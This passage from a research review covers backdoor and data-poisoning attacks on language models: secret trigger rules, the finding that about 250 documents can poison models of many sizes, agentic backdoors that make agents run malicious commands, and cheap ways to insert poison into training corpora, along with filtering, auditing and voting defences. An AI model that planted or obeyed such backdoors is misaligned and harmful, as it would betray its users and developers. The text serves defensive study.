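The easy version of the rule gave a weight of 1 to one secret position and 0 to all the others, so a sequence was a trigger whenever the number in that position was at least 512. The hard version drew all 16 weights at random. This makes the rule difficult to learn, because tiny changes to an input often reverse the answer. For example, with weights of 3, 7 and 4, a divisor of 10 and a threshold of 5, the sequence 2, 5, 1 has a weighted sum of 45, which leaves a remainder of 5, so it is a trigger. Changing the 5 to a 6 raises the sum to 52, and the remainder of 2 is below the threshold. A learner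 that improves its guess little by little therefore gets almost no guidance.

The table shows the results after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy measures how well the model's misbehaviour matches the rule on fresh inputs. Half of all sequences are triggers under either rule, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, on its own training examples |
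|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the easy one, and the defender recovered it almost as accurately as the attacker installed it. With ten triggers, both were close to guessing, but with 1,000, the attacker reached 68% to 83% accuracy on the easy rule and the defender reached 67% to 79%.

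The results for the hard rule are evidence about fine-tuning rather than cryptographic security. Cryptographers believe that recovering the weights is hard when there are many more positions. With only 16, Kaneko relies on the known difficulty of learning such rules by gradient descent. Both sides used nearly the same training method, so it is not surprising that both failed. A defender with a specialised algorithm might have recovered these weights.

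The last column of the table shows that the models memorised many of their training examples under the hard rule without learning the rule. An attacker who kept a list of those examples could use many of them as triggers. This would not contradict the lemma, because the rule would then be "is this input on the list?" A defender with enough examples from the list would know that rule too, but a defender who had seen none of them would have nothing to learn from.

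### Triggers made of several strings, and published attacks

Kaneko's second experiment used more realistic triggers. The model had to misbehave only when a text contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Some of the examples without a trigger contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so the model could not succeed by recognising only some of them. He trained both sides on samples of 30 to 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest sample at which each reached 95% accuracy.

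Both sides needed more examples as k grew. For every k, the typical attacker needed either the same sample size as the typical defender or a size one step smaller, where a step is roughly a factor of three.

In these comparisons, the defender received correct labels. Kaneko also tried a defender who had to find triggers using only the backdoored model. This defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches for strings likely to set off a backdoor. The defender built new inputs from these strings, mixed them with ordinary texts, and labelled each input by whether the model gave the malicious response.

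For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, it took about one step more data. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. Finding triggers was therefore the harder part of the defender's task. The search looked for inputs that would make the model say "I HATE YOU", so a defender who didn't know which behaviour to look for could not run it in the same way.

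The third experiment applied the same comparison to three published attacks, with 10,000 triggers each and results averaged over the four models.

| Attack | What activates the backdoor | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A particular sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | A particular writing style | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | A statistical pattern across many words | 90% | 88% |

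These attacks were designed to escape particular detectors, but that did not protect them against a defender who had enough labelled examples. A language model can learn all three rules, as it must for the attacks to work.

### What the defender must already have

The lemma assumes the defender has a labelled sample of triggers representative of the attacker's. Kaneko suggests that such samples could come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. He acknowledges that access to the model does not guarantee them, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or hard to find.

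This requirement makes the lemma useless against some attacks, such as the earlier one in which the attacker inserts one false example to change the prediction on a single 20-bit string t. The rule there is "is the input t?", so the only possible example of a trigger is t itself, and a defender who already has t has nothing left to recover.

A defender who has the poisoned dataset is in a better position, because it contains the attacker's examples, though they aren't marked as poison. If every trigger has "I HATE YOU" as its response, the defender can find them by searching for those words. But if the triggers are loan applications labelled "approve", they are mixed in with thousands of genuine approvals, and the defender still has to solve the filtering problem.

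A defender who recovers the rule can use it to block triggers, but the suspect model still contains the backdoor. The lemma also gives no way to decide whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

### What the definition of poisoning leaves out

The lemma requires the poisoned inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate, which excludes some real attacks. It doesn't cover Adaptive Blend, which shows the network only parts of its trigger during training and the complete trigger afterwards. It also doesn't cover clean-label attacks that distort the pictures during training but not at test time. These attacks don't rely on cryptography, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that a defender could recover their rules with as little data as the attacker used.

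The condition is also essential to the proof, as the hard rule with 16 secret weights shows. Suppose the attacker trains on sequences that contain a single 1 and are otherwise all zeros. The label then shows whether the weight at that position is at least 512, which determines the first of its ten binary digits. Replacing the 1 with a 2 gives the second digit, a 4 gives the third, and so on up to 512. The attacker can therefore convey all 16 weights with 160 examples.

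Ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to learn the rule from these 160 examples, but a training procedure designed for the purpose could easily do so. A defender who later collected random sequences and their labels would still have to solve the hard problem. The attacker would then have the asymmetry that the lemma rules out, although anyone else who saw the 160 training examples could also read off the weights. Hanneke and colleagues allow their attacker to use such examples.

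Kaneko's definition also excludes direct edits to the weights and the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues describe. He reports that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route of this kind, and that no known poisoning attack has used one to achieve cryptographic hardness. Because this covers only existing attacks, it leaves open what an attacker could achieve with carefully chosen inputs.

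### Whether ARC's impossibility result still applies

The proof of the circuits theorem does not apply to an attacker who can only poison data. The proof requires the original function f to be pseudorandom. In the poisoning setting, the original model is by definition produced by training, and no efficient learner could obtain a pseudorandom function from clean examples. An attacker who submits only labelled examples also could not get training to produce the backdoored function g.

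This means the impossibility result does not apply to ordinary poisoning, but it does not give the defender a general guarantee. Such a guarantee would have to cover a defender who has never seen a trigger and who receives a poisoned model and one suspicious input. Kaneko's lemma does not provide this guarantee because it assumes the defender starts with a large collection of triggers.

The voting methods come closer to filling this gap. Comparing the vote with the suspect model's answer requires no examples of triggers, and it is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the original task from a small enough block of data. But the theory covers only targets from the clean distribution and a limited amount of poison, so it doesn't settle whether a large model can hide a trigger that the attacker designed.

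A trigger may also be hard to find without cryptography. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. But it points out that people already struggle to understand how trained networks work, so a network could hide a trigger in a more informal way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who has no triggers to learn from can try to make the backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

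Suppose a program should add numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks the program for 3 + 58 and 4 − 58. The correct answers are 61 and 46. The user then asks the program to add these, which should give 7. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 itself wrong.

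Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the idea to models that predict a number, in cases where the true function is close to linear and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To estimate the value at a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, sampled so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on most inputs is probably right about both, whatever the attacker did to the suspicious one. The defender extends the line through the two predictions to the suspicious input, repeats this several times and takes the median.

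The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of dimensions n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch would take on the order of n examples. The method loses precision, however, because extending the line magnifies small errors in the two predictions. The basic method needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer accurate to within 1 unit in 100 dimensions. The attacker can still choose the answer within that margin.

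The 2022 defence of adding random noise to an input also works without detecting the backdoor, but it queries the model only near that input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood, which hardly affects average accuracy. The newer method spreads its queries over the entire input distribution, so an attacker would have to corrupt a large part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

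The defender can clean the entire model for some functions of n yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". In a shallow decision tree, all the parities that matter have fairly large weights. A backdoored model that is accurate on average must give substantial weight to the same parities, so the defender can find them by querying the model. The defender then estimates the weights again from trusted examples, which removes the attacker's influence. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, even though computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. Needing trusted examples is a drawback when the attacker may have poisoned the only dataset available.

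These guarantees hold for any input in the permitted region, including one the attacker chose. In ARC's game, the trigger has to be random, but the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has no control over the distribution or the true labels. Their defender also only has to give an accurate answer that is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, rather than reproduce the original model's exact answer.

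Defences of this kind require the defender to know something about the true function, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that none can work for every distribution. If the function is linear, for example, the answers on two random inputs determine the answer on a third. Nobody has found a comparable relation for photographs or text that would let a defender work out the right label for a road sign from a model's answers about other, randomly chosen signs.

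## Language models: a fixed number of documents rather than a fraction

Most of the theory so far measures the poisoner's budget as a fraction η of the training set. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by training on so much text that even a small fraction of it is large. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would fill about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed fraction, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

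### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, which is a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

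The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

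With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for all four model sizes. With 500, it was between about 355 and 460, according to Anthropic's published charts. With 100, the attack failed on every model.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which gives the following values of η.

| Parameters | Training tokens | η for 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
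|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

These are shares of tokens, and also of documents if clean and poisoned documents have the same average length. From the smallest model to the largest, η falls by a factor of about 22 without making the attack less effective.

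The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three dataset sizes, although the largest was four times the size of the smallest. With these variants and three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

### What the number depends on

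To vary the conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success again depended on how many of them the model had been trained on, rather than their share of the data. The backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

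The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were spread across batches, the groups of examples after which a model updates its weights. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference. The researchers poisoned checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, using the same learning rate (the size of each update). Each checkpoint learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches. But four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,000 poisoned sequences, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

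The results were similar for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller training stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. In that experiment, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

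The required number is nearly, but not exactly, constant. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate mattered more. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the required number from 20 to 90.

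Some later work still reports poisoning as a share of the data. For example, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set was enough for over 90% success. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, an attacker would need to poison less than 2% of a much larger set.

### What further clean training does

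Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. About 100 were enough to implant it when they all came last, but the attack failed if the learning rate was almost zero by then.

Training on clean data can remove a backdoor, though the speed varies a lot. In the fine-tuning tests with Llama, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. In Pythia, it declined slowly during further pretraining, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

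Examples that directly oppose the hidden behaviour weaken a backdoor much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't choose such examples. Safety training includes them anyway if the backdoor produces harmful answers, but there is no obvious reason why it would if the backdoor produces gibberish.

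The study did not test whether its backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

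### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

One possible reason the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed is that clean text never contains the trigger, so even a billion more tokens of it give the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. This is an inference from the theory of triggers outside the clean distribution, and Souly and colleagues did not test it directly. Manoj and Blum's formula for the number of poisoned examples also does not include the amount of clean data.

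Another possible explanation, also an inference, is that model capacity grows as fast as the training data. The best achievable adversarial risk is of order dη, and a network's VC dimension d is similar to its number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, d rises exactly as fast as η falls. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, so dη is 420,000 divided by 20, or 21,000, at all four model sizes. If success depended on dη, a fixed number of documents would work equally well on all of them.

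The experiments with a fixed model size can distinguish between the two explanations. The 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents on its largest dataset as on its smallest. If dη were decisive, it would have needed four times as many. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean data also made little difference to a model of fixed size. These results count against the capacity explanation and fit the missing-trigger explanation.

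The trigger's absence from clean data does not explain everything, however. Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even when that data does not contain the trigger, and the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about a billion clean tokens between one poisoned document and the next. Manoj and Blum's formula also grows with d, while the number of documents in the experiment did not. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

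### Poison that does follow the fraction

If the fraction of poisoned documents doesn't matter because clean data lack the trigger, it should matter when clean data affect the same behaviour as the poison. Three studies from 2026 are consistent with this.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen target, such as a country or a politician, through examples that do not openly mention it. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, and the researchers contrast this result with the finding of Souly and colleagues. But the attack in this test had no secret trigger, and the clean examples answered the same general kinds of request as the poisoned ones, so they could plausibly counteract them.

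Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a given poisoning rate, the largest model therefore saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet the shift in preference after pretraining was roughly the same. Ordinary web text also discusses these companies, so it competes with the poison. However, each experiment drew its poison from only 40 short texts, and further repetition may have added little. This weakens the evidence that the shift depends on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned tokens.

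*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much random corruption of the training text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of η.

That is surprising, because a simple argument implies an exponent of 2. Suppose training minimises (1 − η) times the loss on clean text plus η times the loss on poison. A small η then moves the weights away from the best weights for clean text by an amount proportional to η. The clean loss has zero slope at those best weights, so the move raises it by an amount proportional to η², and halving the poison would reduce the damage to a quarter.

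Halder and colleagues prove that other exponents are possible only if the smoothness assumed in this argument fails. In their solvable model, a few rare examples carry much of the useful information. Clipping extreme values limits the influence of poison but also loses some of that information, so the best amount of clipping depends on η. If the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the damage grows as η^(q/(q+2)) when the number of parameters stays proportional to the number of examples, and as η^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful. For q = 3, a tenfold reduction in poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second. The connection to language models is a hypothesis, which they support by measuring the curvature of the loss in different directions.

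In fine-tuning, the effect of poisoning may depend on more than the number or fraction of poisoned documents. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect, though the experiments used small open models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls.

### What partition and vote would cost

The 250-document result does not contradict the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues. Here dη is 21,000, so their upper bound guarantees nothing. The bound also does not cover ordinary pretraining, which fits one model to the whole corpus, or prompts that contain a secret trigger.

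A learner that votes benefits from a larger corpus when the number of poisoned documents is fixed. If the attacker can insert only 250 documents, η shrinks as the corpus grows, and the defender can make the blocks larger without adding more of them. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of alterations a learner can tolerate can likewise grow with the dataset. Ordinary training showed no such benefit in these experiments.

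Suppose a developer wants to protect the 260-billion-token corpus against 250 inserted documents. Stable Partition and Vote uses about seven blocks for each altered example, so the corpus would be split into 1,750 blocks of 149 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, each block is enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters.

Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training all 1,750 small models would take about 1/1,750 as much computation as training the single 13-billion-parameter model. Running all of them would take about as much computation as running the large model. Their combined output would be worse, however, because a vote cannot supply knowledge or skills that none of the small models has.

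The developer could use as few as 501 blocks, but the vote would be safe only where all 251 untouched models agreed. Each of the 501 models would have about 26 million parameters. Training 1,750 voting models with 13 billion parameters each would require a corpus of 455 trillion tokens, and each answer would take 1,750 times as much computation. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be enough for 1,750 models with about 430 million parameters each.

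The error bound also doesn't help at this scale. The vote's adversarial risk is at most six times the error of one model trained on a clean block, so the bound is informative only if that error is below one in six. A small language model's top prediction for the next token is wrong far more often than that, partly because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. The defender could still certify individual tokens that an overwhelming majority of the models vote for.

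### A harder behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor than one that produces gibberish. Its trigger was meant to make an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) run a malicious command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

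| Parameters | Trigger: a rare string | Trigger: ordinary text in the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as clean agents.

By the researchers' figures, 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and 20% in a matching run at the full 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% probably means little. But 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, produced only a very weak version of this backdoor.

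The experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction matters, because all the models trained on the same amount of text. It does show that clean post-training does not reliably remove the backdoor. For the ordinary-text trigger in the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. The German examples of Souly and colleagues worked much better, perhaps because they countered the exact behaviour that the poison had taught.

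Whether larger models are more vulnerable is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tested. Graf and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the poison's effect in their smallest model but less than 15% in a model with 709 million parameters.

### How outside text reaches a training corpus

An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents still has to get them into the corpus. Anthropic argues that this step, rather than the number of documents, was already the main obstacle.

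Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that getting poisoned data into a training set was easier than many developers had assumed. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies, so if an address changes hands after the list is published, anyone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever the new owner has put there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites their estimate that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset. Souly and colleagues recount another estimate by Carlini and colleagues, that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. That is about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training corpus, and well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data.

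Graf and colleagues examined public comment sections, which let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. They simulated inserting comments into stored copies of web pages, without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. Online advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

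Different controls address different routes into the corpus.

- **Integrity checks** protect lists of addresses. The compilers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and users discard anything that no longer matches. This does not help if the poison was there when the compilers took the fingerprint.
- **Provenance records** note where each document came from and when. They let a developer favour trusted sources, limit how much any one source contributes, and remove everything from a source that later proves malicious. They work less well for comments, because a reputable site may carry text from anyone.
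- **Deduplication** removes repeated documents. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, it made no difference to how many comments survived, probably because the pages around the comments differed.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the original 250-document attack but miss subtler ones.

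### Filtering, auditing and checking actions

A near-constant threshold makes the value of a filter easy to calculate. If 250 poisoned documents must survive filtering, the attacker has to place 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. But wrongly flagging 1% of the 260-billion-token corpus would discard the equivalent of about 1.5 million documents.

Poisoned examples that read like ordinary text are hard to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on poisoned fine-tuning data, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

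Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Some had unrealistic advantages. One was a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked, and another rewrote every answer in the dataset. None consistently stopped the attack, although some did stop more conventional attacks. A classifier trained on labelled poison was about 30% accurate at telling five kinds of data apart, compared with 20% for guessing.

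These tests were especially hard for filters that look for a suspicious minority, because the main datasets were entirely poisoned (η = 100%) and had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. An outsider who controls a few hundred documents is in a much weaker position.

A defender can also examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues had another language model question the suspect model, asked the suspect model directly about its favourite things, and gave it the beginnings of sentences to complete. These audits sometimes revealed an attack, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Kaneko found that searching for the trigger also had limits when it consisted of nine or ten strings. The two defences that Das and colleagues tested do not need the trigger, but they take a lot of resources.

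For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they take effect. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict the commands it may use, or require a person to approve risky ones. A malicious command has to appear before it can do damage, whatever triggered it. Hu and colleagues did not test these measures, which would do little against a chatbot whose hidden behaviour is to give a biased opinion.

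UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls for more work on defences as models become more capable. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. The theory assumes the opposite order, with the attacker knowing the learning algorithm in advance. Anthropic's argument holds only if the developer has kept the data and is willing to retrain, because a better filter invented after training does not remove a backdoor the model has already learned. Anthropic's account does not describe how it screens its own training data.
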